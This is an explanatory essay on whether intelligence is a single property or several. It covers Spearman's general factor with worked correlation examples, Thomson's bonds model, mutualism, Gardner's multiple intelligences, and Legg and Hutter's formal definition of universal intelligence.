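# Is intelligence one property or several? Solving problems, building, winning and making peace

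## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to learn, to reason and to act well on the results. People ascribe it to one another, to other animals and, since the middle of the twentieth century, to machines. Psychologists have tested it for more than a hundred years without agreeing on what it is. According to a 1995 report by the American Psychological Association, two dozen prominent theorists had recently given two dozen somewhat different definitions. Intelligence is hard to define partly because people apply the word to achievements that look very different.

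A mathematician proves a colleague's forty-year-old conjecture. An engineer works out why the pumps in a flood-prone town keep failing and has fewer, simpler ones running before the next rainy season. A head of government holds a quarrelsome coalition together, outlasts two rivals in her own party and wins another term. A mediator spends a year negotiating an agreement between two villages that claim the same pasture, and both still keep to it ten years later. Most people would call all four intelligent, but it is much less clear that they would mean the same thing each time. The mathematician might be a terrible prime minister, and that would not make the proof less impressive. *Many Kinds of Smart (A Continuing Series)*, in Discover Magazine, discusses a real case, a newspaper article in which Walter Isaacson, biographer of both Albert Einstein and Steve Jobs, wondered whether Jobs was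 smart.

Each case stands for a candidate kind of intelligence:

- Problem-solving is finding a correct answer to a question that someone has already set.
- Building is producing something that works in use, including deciding what to make and repairing what fails.
- Winning is getting what one wants where others want something else. Wealth, office and influence all come under it.
- Peace-making is finding and securing terms that people with different aims will accept and keep.

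A fifth candidate is living well, which means choosing aims and conduct that make one's own life and other people's lives go well. It belongs on the list because a person can excel at the other four while pursuing aims that aren't worth having. The philosopher Bai Tongdong makes a related point about machines in City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* (2026). AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, never decided that playing Go mattered, because its objective came from elsewhere.

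Real work mixes these kinds. A 1996 essay on schooling in Education Week pointed out that scientists generate their own problems rather than solving textbook ones, and that their colleagues judge them largely on the importance of the problems they pick. A working mathematician therefore does a good deal besides problem-solving in the narrow sense, such as coming up with conjectures for others to prove. The narrow sense is still useful because it describes what most examinations test.

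The division into problem-solving, building, winning and peace-making is an everyday grouping with no established theory behind it. The closest published precedent is *Intelligence and Its Uses* (Thorndike, 1920), which distinguished abstract intelligence (managing ideas and symbols), mechanical intelligence (managing things and mechanisms) and social intelligence (managing people, and acting wisely among them). Abstract intelligence is close to problem-solving and mechanical intelligence is close to building, but social intelligence covers both winning and peace-making. Thorndike, an educational psychologist at Columbia, thought that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man, and, with certain extra traits, as a parish priest.

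Later psychologists divided intelligence differently. Howard Gardner proposed eight relatively independent intelligences. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Theories of Multiple Intelligences* illustrates them with a programmer, a poet, a street-smart adolescent who becomes a crafty executive, and a basketball team's playmaker. According to the same chapter, Robert Sternberg proposed three: analytical, creative and practical. None of these lists includes peace-making as a separate entry. This is only weak evidence that it isn't a separate kind of intelligence, because without a rule for what counts as one, anyone can lengthen or shorten the list.

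### Four questions that people run together

*Who Owns Intelligence?*, a psychologist's essay on the dispute over the concept, lists "whether intelligence is one thing or many things" first among three unresolved issues. "One thing" has at least four meanings here, and much of the argument goes wrong because people shift from one meaning to another.

One question is whether the abilities correlate across individuals, meaning that people who are better at one tend to be better at the other. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two measurements rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when there is no straight-line tendency either way. For example, suppose five adults are 160, 165, 170, 175 and 180 centimetres tall and weigh 62, 58, 70, 66 and 79 kilograms, respectively. Multiplying each person's difference from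 the average height by their difference from the average weight, then adding the products, gives 210. Dividing this by about 255, the largest total possible for heights and weights with this much spread, gives a correlation of 0.82. The taller people are mostly heavier, with exceptions such as the shortest person outweighing the next shortest.

Height and weight are correlated, but they are two properties, because a person can lose ten kilograms without getting shorter. Likewise, a high correlation between two abilities would not make them one ability. This matters because people's scores on mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists summarise in a single dimension called the general factor. Thorndike had already written that a man notably intelligent in one respect is usually above average in others, but that the correlation is "far from perfect".

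A different question is whether one mechanism produces the abilities. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "intelligence realism" for a position whose first claim is that intelligence is a single, universal computational process in every system that has it. According to the paper, researchers can hold this view without stating it, and it then shows in their methods and in how they interpret their results. Correlations alone cannot confirm the view. Macmillan's *What Is Intelligence?* compares mental abilities to running fast and throwing straight, which are distinct skills that tend to go together in the same people. The chapter also reports a proposal that distinct brain networks enable distinct mental abilities, and that the general factor comes from those networks working together. If that is right, the general factor is a statistical pattern produced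 by several mechanisms.

Whether one definition covers all these abilities is a separate question. Birds and helium balloons both fly, if flying only means staying up in the air, but a bird does it by pushing air downwards and a balloon by weighing less than the air it displaces. Similarly, a definition of intelligence could be broad enough to include the mathematician, the engineer, the head of government and the mediator. It could be a good definition and still leave open whether the four have anything else in common.

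Finally, the word "intelligence" may evaluate more than it describes, as "weed" does. "Weed" covers any plant that a gardener does not want, so no botanical property distinguishes weeds from other plants. An early definition in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* made intellect "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact", which relies partly on the evaluative word "good". The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), thinks that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments that people ought to be having.

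Height and weight can count as one property or two, depending on how the question is read. They correlate. They share some causes, since a longer skeleton makes a person both taller and heavier, but diet changes an adult's weight and not their height. No single definition covers both, unless "size" counts. Both words are descriptive, though calling someone "overweight" also judges them.

Specialists still disagree, and some of the disagreement depends on which of these questions they have in mind. In September 2026 the science magazine Undark published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* (Downes, 2026) reports that the five mostly took human and machine intelligence to be fundamentally different. Emily Bender, a linguist, said the difference lies in how people attach meaning to words. Stephen Downes,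 who writes on learning and technology, thinks the two are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from what each is physically made of. He complained that the interviews give little insight into what makes the difference, and he suspected that the experts do not know, because nobody can yet explain how humans attach meaning to words. The complaint is fair, but it also weakens his own position, because if nobody knows how people do it, nobody can say that machines do it the same way. Both sides are arguing mainly about mechanism, so they could agree on every task that a system can and cannot perform and still disagree about whether its intelligence is fundamentally the same as a human's.

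### Three tests for distinct kinds

It is reasonable to set three requirements for counting two abilities as distinct kinds, each to rule out a different mistake. It must be possible to have either ability without the other, the two must work by different mechanisms, and they must still differ when aims, knowledge and resources are equal.

Finding people who have one ability but lack another is weak evidence that the two are separate if the reverse hardly ever occurs. Many people can add but cannot do calculus, and hardly anyone can do calculus but cannot add, yet a single ability would produce this pattern if calculus required more of it. The evidence is stronger when cases occur in both directions, as with sprinters who cannot hit a target and darts players who cannot run. Thorndike gave examples in both directions for abstract thought and the handling of affairs. A man in an asylum played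 first-rate chess but could not manage most matters, and a nationally famous editor, speaker and executive never managed to pass freshman mathematics. These are anecdotes, and Thorndike granted that such extremes are rare. A person who takes two versions of the same test will also usually get two different scores, so some people will score unevenly across different tests even if only one ability underlies them. Uneven scores are therefore evidence of separate abilities only if the gaps are larger than those retesting alone produces.

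Mechanisms matter because two different abilities can produce the same results. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. Correct answers alone could not show whether he was doing arithmetic, so the psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed the conditions. Hans mostly failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Pfungst found that the horse was watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do. If she is right, a person and a program can get the same score in different ways.

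Whether two abilities share a mechanism depends on how closely we look. Everything a human brain does has much the same mechanism at the level of nerve cells, but even reading and counting may have different mechanisms at the level of particular brain networks. We therefore have to specify the level when answering the question. The useful level is probably the one at which damage, training or a change of conditions can alter one ability without affecting the other.

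Differences in knowledge, resources and aims can also be mistaken for differences in ability. Millions of people speak French but not Japanese, or the reverse, but a typical infant learns whichever of the two it grows up hearing, so the difference between the adults comes from exposure. Thorndike saw the same problem in his own tests. If John has spent his life thinking with words and James with chemical and electrical symbols, a mostly verbal test overrates John and underrates James. A candidate with ten times an opponent's budget may win without being any better at winning elections, and a leader who never ends a war may not want it to end.

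This demand is the hardest to apply, and it can go too far. Some of what a mediator knows, such as how proud people back down without seeming to, may make up most of her skill, and an experiment that equalised such knowledge would remove the skill being studied. Researchers could instead compare how fast people improve with the same teaching and practice. That approach fits Thorndike's own definition of mechanical intelligence as an ability to *learn* to manage things, but it would take years for an ability like peace-making.

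### Scores, for people and for machines

Applying any of these tests requires measuring abilities, and some are far easier to measure than others. By 1920, short timed written tests on opposites, analogies and number series gave a rough measure of abstract intelligence, and the American army had used such tests on nearly two million recruits. Tests of mechanical intelligence were still being developed. Thorndike described one in which people reassembled objects of increasing difficulty, from a nut and bolt to an intricate lock, and another in which they built a cart, a derrick and a boat from a box of materials. He had little to offer for measuring social intelligence. A child could pick out the worried lady from a set of photographs, but he doubted that pictures could replace real people, who respond, or the time it takes to adapt to them.

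AI systems are usually tested with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers and outside researchers score and compare them. A well-known example is Humanity's Last Exam. ScienceBlog reports that nearly 1,000 subject experts from more than 500 institutions wrote its 2,500 questions because leading models already scored above 90 per cent on MMLU, an older benchmark that had been considered a serious measure of machine intelligence only a few years before. Each question has an answer that its writer knew in advance, so a high score is mainly evidence of problem-solving, and any conclusion about other abilities is an inference.

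With people, the inference is often reasonable. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually also read a contract and hold a conversation about it, because those abilities go together in people. Researchers have to establish separately whether they go together in machines. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between Mitchell and her fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, warns that systems which pass the bar exam or the medical licensing exam cannot necessarily do the other things we would expect of a person who passed. The extreme case is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses it as a prime example of narrow AI, because it was better than humans at chess but could not apply that ability to unrelated problems. Today's language models can do a much wider variety of tasks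 than Deep Blue could, so their scores on different tasks may well correlate, and researchers can check whether they do.

Elections and treaties have no correct answers to score people against, so most of the evidence on winning and peacemaking has to come from careers, firms and negotiations. The people compared there seldom started with the same aims, knowledge or resources.

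## The general factor in human test scores

The general factor, or g, summarises the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most consistently replicated findings in psychology. It is harder to tell whether g is also an ability that people have more or less of.

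### Twenty-two schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared how well children did at school with how finely they could tell apart tones, shades and weights. His best-known figures come from 22 boys at a preparatory school. Their ranks in classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and music gave fifteen correlations, ranging from 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music to 0.83 between classics and French.

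The correlations also followed an order. Classics correlated most strongly with the other subjects, followed by French, English and mathematics. Pitch discrimination, though not an academic subject, followed the same order, correlating 0.66 with classics, 0.65 with French, 0.54 with English and 0.45 with mathematics. Spearman explained this by supposing that every measure combines something common to all of them with something specific to itself, so a subject with a larger common share correlates more strongly with everything else. He concluded that all intellectual activities have in common "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". Much of the later dispute is about whether it is one function or a group. Spearman left its psychological nature for later work.

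Spearman also made a bolder claim that depends on a correction for measurement error. If two tests are noisy, the correlation between their scores understates the correlation between the abilities behind them, and dividing by a measure of the tests' reliability compensates for this. Spearman applied the correction to the correlation between what the school subjects had in common and what pitch and music had in common. One version gave 1.04, which is impossible for a true correlation, and another gave 0.96. He took the mean, 1.00, and concluded that the two were exactly the same thing. A sample of 22 boys is too small to justify that precision, because an observed correlation of 0.40 in such a sample is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.7. The positive manifold is well established because later researchers found it in far larger samples.

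### How a factor comes out of correlations

Suppose a large group of people take four tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, copying patterns with blocks, and repeating strings of digits. Suppose also that each score combines a part common to all four tests with a part specific to that test, and that the specific parts are unrelated to one another. A test's loading is its correlation with the common part. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for blocks and 0.5 for digits.

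The common part is then the only thing that connects any two tests, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. For vocabulary and arithmetic this is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The other pairs work the same way:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Blocks | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Blocks | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
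| Digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis runs this calculation backwards. The researcher starts with the six correlations and looks for loadings that would reproduce them. For vocabulary, the researcher multiplies its correlations with arithmetic and blocks, then divides by the correlation between arithmetic and blocks. The loadings of arithmetic and blocks cancel out, leaving the square of vocabulary's loading. That gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Using digits in place of blocks gives 0.64 again. If the two results had differed, a single factor would not have fitted the table exactly.

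A quicker check for any four tests is to split them into two pairs and multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. The tests can be paired in three ways, and here the products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which all equal 0.168. For the four school subjects of Spearman's boys, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. These differ slightly, but chance could easily produce the gap in so small a group.

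Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in a test's scores (its variance) that the factor accounts for. The shares here are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, so the factor explains an average of 43.5 per cent across the four tests. Researchers usually report 40 to 50 per cent for real batteries. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which reviews the human findings before turning to birds, puts the figure for full IQ tests at about half. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which also counts part of what is peculiar to each test. With that method, the first component of this same table would account for 57 per cent. By either method, much of the difference between people's scores on any one test is unrelated to g.

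### The same table without a general ability

The loadings reproduce the correlations because the example assumed a common part, but this doesn't show that such correlations always come from one. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor.

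Thomson imagined a mind made of many small processes, which he called bonds. They could be inherited traits, pieces of information, practised skills or habits of thought. Suppose there are 10,000 independent bonds, so that a person's strength in one doesn't predict their strength in another. Each test draws on a random sample of them. Vocabulary uses 64 per cent of the bonds, arithmetic 49, blocks 36 and digits 25.

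Vocabulary therefore uses 6,400 processes and arithmetic uses 4,900. Because the draws are random, vocabulary will also use about 64 per cent of arithmetic's processes, or 3,136. The correlation is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, which gives 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56. In general, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of the shares of processes they use. For the other five pairs it is 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, as in the table. A factor analyst who saw only the scores would report a general factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

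*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) argues that this result is less impressive than it looks. Every bond can contribute to any test, so in his view each one is already a small piece of general ability. The percentages also play the same role as the earlier loadings, and chance adds nothing once we take averages. He has a point, because a person's total strength across all 10,000 processes correlates 0.8 with vocabulary, which is exactly the loading. But the total is only a sum. Two people can reach the same total through mostly different processes, and improving one process leaves the other 9,999 unchanged. The total is therefore very different from a single power that drives every performance, even though the scores look the same.

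A newer rival makes the correlations a product of growing up. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), compare the mind to a lake. Water quality, plants and fish may all support one another, so a lake that does well on one measure would tend to do well on the rest. An ecologist could extract a general factor from a survey of lakes, although no single ingredient makes a lake good. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies let the child use memory more efficiently. They call this mutualism, and their equation for the growth of one ability is:

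dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of the ability, aᵢ is its speed of growth and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends mainly on biology. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches that limit. The second adds the help it receives from each other ability, with strength Mᵢⱼ. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus all the help received.

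Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew the limits independently, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for another. Without mutual help, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When they set every M to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. Solving the equations shows that each ability ends up proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all sixteen limits. Because that sum enters every score a person gets, a slightly favourable set of limits raises all of them. As in Thomson's model, people can get high scores in different ways, one through memory and another through language. In another run, they removed the mutual help and made the limits themselves correlate, as someone who believes in one underlying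 ability would expect, and the results looked almost the same.

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory, which develops Thomson's idea. They replace his random draw with a structured one, in which any test item requires several processes. Some are specific to words, numbers or shapes, and others are executive, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. Tests of all kinds need the executive processes, so these account for most of the overlap. Strength in one process can't fully make up for weakness in another. Someone who loses track of the steps in a spatial puzzle will fail it however well they can picture shapes. In this theory, g summarizes the overlap and doesn't correspond to any single process.

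### What would tell the theories apart

More tables of correlations won't do it. *Measuring mental capacity*, a comparison of Thomson's model with Spearman's, finds the two statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Mutualism, too, is equivalent to a factor model in some of its versions. The theories differ over what should happen when something changes:

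- If one underlying ability produces the correlations, anything that raises it should raise all the tests, roughly in line with their loadings. Practice that improves only vocabulary should stay with vocabulary.
- If Thomson is right, practice should also help on other tests that use the same processes.
- Mutualism predicts that a gain in one ability will speed up the later growth of others.
- Process overlap theory predicts broad effects from damage or improvement to executive processes, and narrow effects from changes to specific ones.

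Some older findings count against Thomson's version, and van der Maas and colleagues list three that critics had raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few processes. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, but if tests sampled randomly from a common pool of processes, the damage would affect many abilities. These objections are much weaker against process overlap theory, because it does not assume that tests sample processes at random.

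The theory of a single cause has a different problem: nobody has found the cause. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory and brain size, among others. All of these seem to matter, but none is generally accepted as the single cause of g. Tredoux puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence in adults at about 0.4, so brain size would account for about 16 per cent of the variation in their intelligence.

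In a 1949 study, test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18, while scores from about the age of 11 predicted it well. This fits mutualism, because abilities that start out unrelated and gradually strengthen one another would produce such a pattern. But infants can't take vocabulary tests, so the early scores may have measured something else.

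A more direct approach is to follow the same children and see whether those ahead in one ability later gain more in another. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites such evidence for vocabulary and matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of shapes). But *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* points out that these studies are often small or measure people only twice.

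The newest dispute shows how fragile such results can be. In 2026 a team led by Ren reported that associative learning and abstract reasoning reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin could not obtain the data, so in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five statistical models. Ren's type of model suggested that better learning led to better reasoning later, but the effect of reasoning on learning was too small to distinguish from zero. Two models that reversed the order of time suggested the opposite effects, a fourth showed none, and a fifth included no influence between the abilities. All five fitted the data very well. Sorjonen and colleagues have also disputed the earlier finding on vocabulary and reasoning.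 None of this refutes mutualism, because data that fit all five models can't rule out any of them. An experiment would be better evidence, for example one in which researchers taught vocabulary intensively to randomly chosen children and tested whether their reasoning then grew faster than other children's.

Average test scores rose over much of the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. *To g or Not to g?* (2026), an analysis of children aged 7 to 15, concludes that the size of the gains differs between subtests and that a model with only a general factor may miss this. Evidently, abilities that correlate among children tested in the same year can still change by different amounts over time, which is hard to explain by a rise in g alone. A single cause may still explain the differences between children of the same generation, while several others explain the differences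 between generations.

### Between one ability and a hundred

Spearman divided test performance into a general factor and a factor specific to each test, which was too simple even for his own data. He compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and found that what the Latin pair shared correlated only 0.86 with what the French pair shared. Squaring that gives 74 per cent, so about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that language. Psychologists now call a factor shared by some tests but not all of them a group factor.

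In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave group factors the central role. He developed methods for extracting several factors at once and proposed seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. The same correlations can usually support either one large factor with smaller ones beneath it or several factors of equal rank, just as a position on a map can be given by distance and bearing or by two coordinates. A reanalysis of Thurstone's data found that a general factor could explain them as well. Thurstone later allowed his abilities to correlate, and abilities that all correlate positively have a general factor of their own.

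John Carroll, another American psychologist, re-analysed more than 400 data sets for a 1993 book. He arranged abilities in three layers, or strata, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a handful of broad ones above them and g at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines this scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes a version with nine broad abilities, including short-term memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability, and over 100 narrow ones. Geary (2025), in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*, treats the hierarchy as settled but the nature of g as still in dispute.

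Two of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallised, are especially important. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. Crystallised ability consists of the knowledge and skills that people build up, in Cattell's account, by applying their fluid ability to what their school and culture teach. Fluid ability peaks in early adulthood, while crystallised ability tends to keep improving. This difference suggests that they depend on different mechanisms. But the case for treating them as separate abilities is weaker once we hold knowledge equal, because crystallised ability is largely knowledge.

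Van der Maas and colleagues also produced a hierarchy of factors without including a general ability in their model. They sorted the sixteen simulated abilities into four groups and made abilities help each other more within groups (0.08) than between them (0.02). Explaining the scores then required four group factors, which correlated with one another and so yielded a general factor above them. A hierarchy is therefore no better evidence for a single cause than the positive manifold was.

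### Gardner's eight intelligences

Howard Gardner thought that this whole tradition had started in the wrong place, with tests. His intelligences are linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (recognising and classifying living things). In *Frames of Mind* (1983), which introduced all but the last, he set out eight criteria for a candidate:

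- Brain damage can destroy it or spare it separately.
- Some people, such as prodigies and savants, are exceptional at it without being exceptional at everything.
- It has an identifiable core operation, as music has sensitivity to pitch.
- It develops along its own path from novice to expert.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Laboratory experiments support its separateness.
- Findings from mental testing support it too.
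- People can express it in a system of symbols, such as writing or musical notation.

Several of these criteria resemble the requirements that two abilities can occur separately and work by different mechanisms. The criteria are sensible, but Gardner did not require a candidate to meet all of them. He admitted that selecting an intelligence was closer to an artistic judgement than to a scientific assessment, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about the list.

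Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the theory in *Beyond g* (2006). They gave 200 adults sixteen tests, two for each of the eight intelligences, and found a large general factor. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on it, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests loaded less.

Gardner replied that they had misunderstood the core of his theory. He questioned whether some of the tests measured the intended intelligences, and he attributed the high loadings to the verbal demands that most of the tests shared. The verbal explanation is less convincing for spatial tests, which rely mainly on shapes. His complaint about measurement is stronger for the interpersonal tests, because answering questions about other people's feelings is different from dealing with those people. Thorndike had the same worry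 in 1920, and it also applies to later tests of emotional intelligence. But the claim that the intelligences are relatively independent is a claim about correlations, so if the available tests are unsuitable, it remains unsupported until someone produces better ones.

The study partly supports both sides. Calling five of the abilities separate intelligences hides how strongly they correlate, but the musical and bodily results suggest that the general factor is weaker in tests that rely less on reasoning with words, numbers and diagrams.

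### Differences between people

A person's g score shows where they stand in a group. Psychologists derive g from correlations, which describe how differences on one test go with differences on another. It is not a faculty inside a person's head that does the thinking, though people often speak of it that way. If everyone in a town had exactly the same abilities, they would all still read, count and make plans, but a psychologist could find no g there because there would be no differences to correlate.

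The size of g therefore depends on who is in the group. Tests of students at Columbia University correlated only 0.09 with one another on average. Spearman explained this partly by noting that universities select able people, so students differ less from one another, which lowers the correlations. He also thought the testing was poor, probably rightly, since each student took 22 tests in 45 minutes while an observer also took notes on the shape of his nose, ears and lips.

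Psychology has long distinguished the study of how cognition works in general from the study of how individuals differ. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that the two are still largely separate disciplines. A finding from one may not apply to the other. For example, nobody could run without lungs, but almost everyone has two, so the number of lungs explains almost none of the differences in how fast people run.

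*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) looked for this gap in children's development. In one of its four studies, the researchers tested children three times, a year apart, starting between the ages of about 6 and 11. The pattern of correlations between children stayed highly stable, but the children who improved across the board in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another study, children aged 5 to 7 had 30 sessions of attention training, and their abilities were much less correlated within each child over time than between children. Demetriou and colleagues conclude that g had very little to do with how individual children changed. These two studies are stronger evidence than the other two because they observed the children at least three times, while the others relied partly on data generated by a model.

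Geary suggests that g may be "just a summary variable", in which case people could reach similar scores with different strengths and weaknesses in their brain networks. The score can still be useful, because it predicts school results and, to a degree, performance at work. Similarly, an index of share prices is informative even though it doesn't make the companies profitable.

### What the tests contain

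A factor can only summarise the tests that went into it. Full IQ batteries typically contain 11 to 17 measures of memory, basic mathematics, spatial reasoning and reasoning by analogy, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. The revised Wechsler scale, long a standard test for adults, had 11 tests. People taking it defined words, explained how two things were alike, answered questions about general knowledge and common sense, did arithmetic and repeated digits. They also put pictures in order, found what was missing from a picture, copied patterns with blocks, assembled puzzles and matched symbols to numbers.

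Nearly all of these tasks are problem-solving in the narrow sense. The blocks and puzzles come closest to building, but the examiner supplies the pieces and the design, and nothing has to keep working after the test. The test-taker faces no opponent and doesn't have to find a solution that two parties will accept. The same limit applies when researchers extract a general factor from the benchmark scores of AI models. To find out whether building, winning or making peace belongs to the positive manifold, researchers would have to measure it and see how it correlated with the other scores.

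## Intelligence defined as the ability to achieve goals

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it can't put a dog, a fly and a chess program on the same scale. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) looked for a definition that could. They examined what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. The definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment. The individual can succeed to varying degrees, which implies a goal, and has to learn and adapt, which implies that the environment can surprise it. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts.

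The ability to achieve goals is probably the best candidate for a single definition of every kind of intelligence. An examination is an environment where success means answering correctly. For an engineer, success means building pumps that still run in the rainy season. A head of government has to keep her job among rivals who want it, and a mediator needs two villages to keep their word after she leaves. The definition doesn't list reasoning, planning or memory, because Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and a machine might achieve the same effect with capacities that people lack. The definition also takes goals as given, so an agent could be highly intelligent while pursuing something worthless.

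### The formula

Legg and Hutter turn the sentence into mathematics by having an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, winning a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds, so a good agent would notice the pattern and switch to guessing two.

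The agent's intelligence is its expected reward added up over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every μ in E

- π is the agent, which the theory describes completely by how it would act after any sequence of events.
- μ is an environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
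- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

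Averaging also separates intelligence from luck. Suppose a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and offers them one at a time. Everyone who says yes to any of the first twelve gets the money, so any sensible person says yes to the thirteenth. But the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who accepts that one. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck" and count yes as the intelligent answer because it was the best choice on the evidence. A career in business or politics contains few comparable decisions to average, so one success is weak evidence of intelligence even if intelligence is the ability to succeed.

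Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one environment with a small weight and the machine is useless elsewhere. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, would score higher. AIXI, an ideal agent, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI or calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. A tester can only try the agent on a sample of environments and estimate the rest.

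The formula does not specify how an intelligent system must work. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a huge table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a table did well in enough environments, they would not care how it worked. Building and making peace could therefore both count as intelligence under this definition, even if they depend on entirely different mechanisms.

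Aims and outside resources, on the other hand, are equal because the two agents pursue the same reward in the same environment with the same means, so a candidate can't score higher by having a larger campaign budget. But the agents may start with different knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about Earth. Google's self-driving system would be much safer on the road, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

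### Optimisation and its cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has a less formal version of the same idea, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering events towards outcomes one prefers. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring it by how few of the possible outcomes are as good as the one achieved. If only one in 1,024 is, that is ten bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

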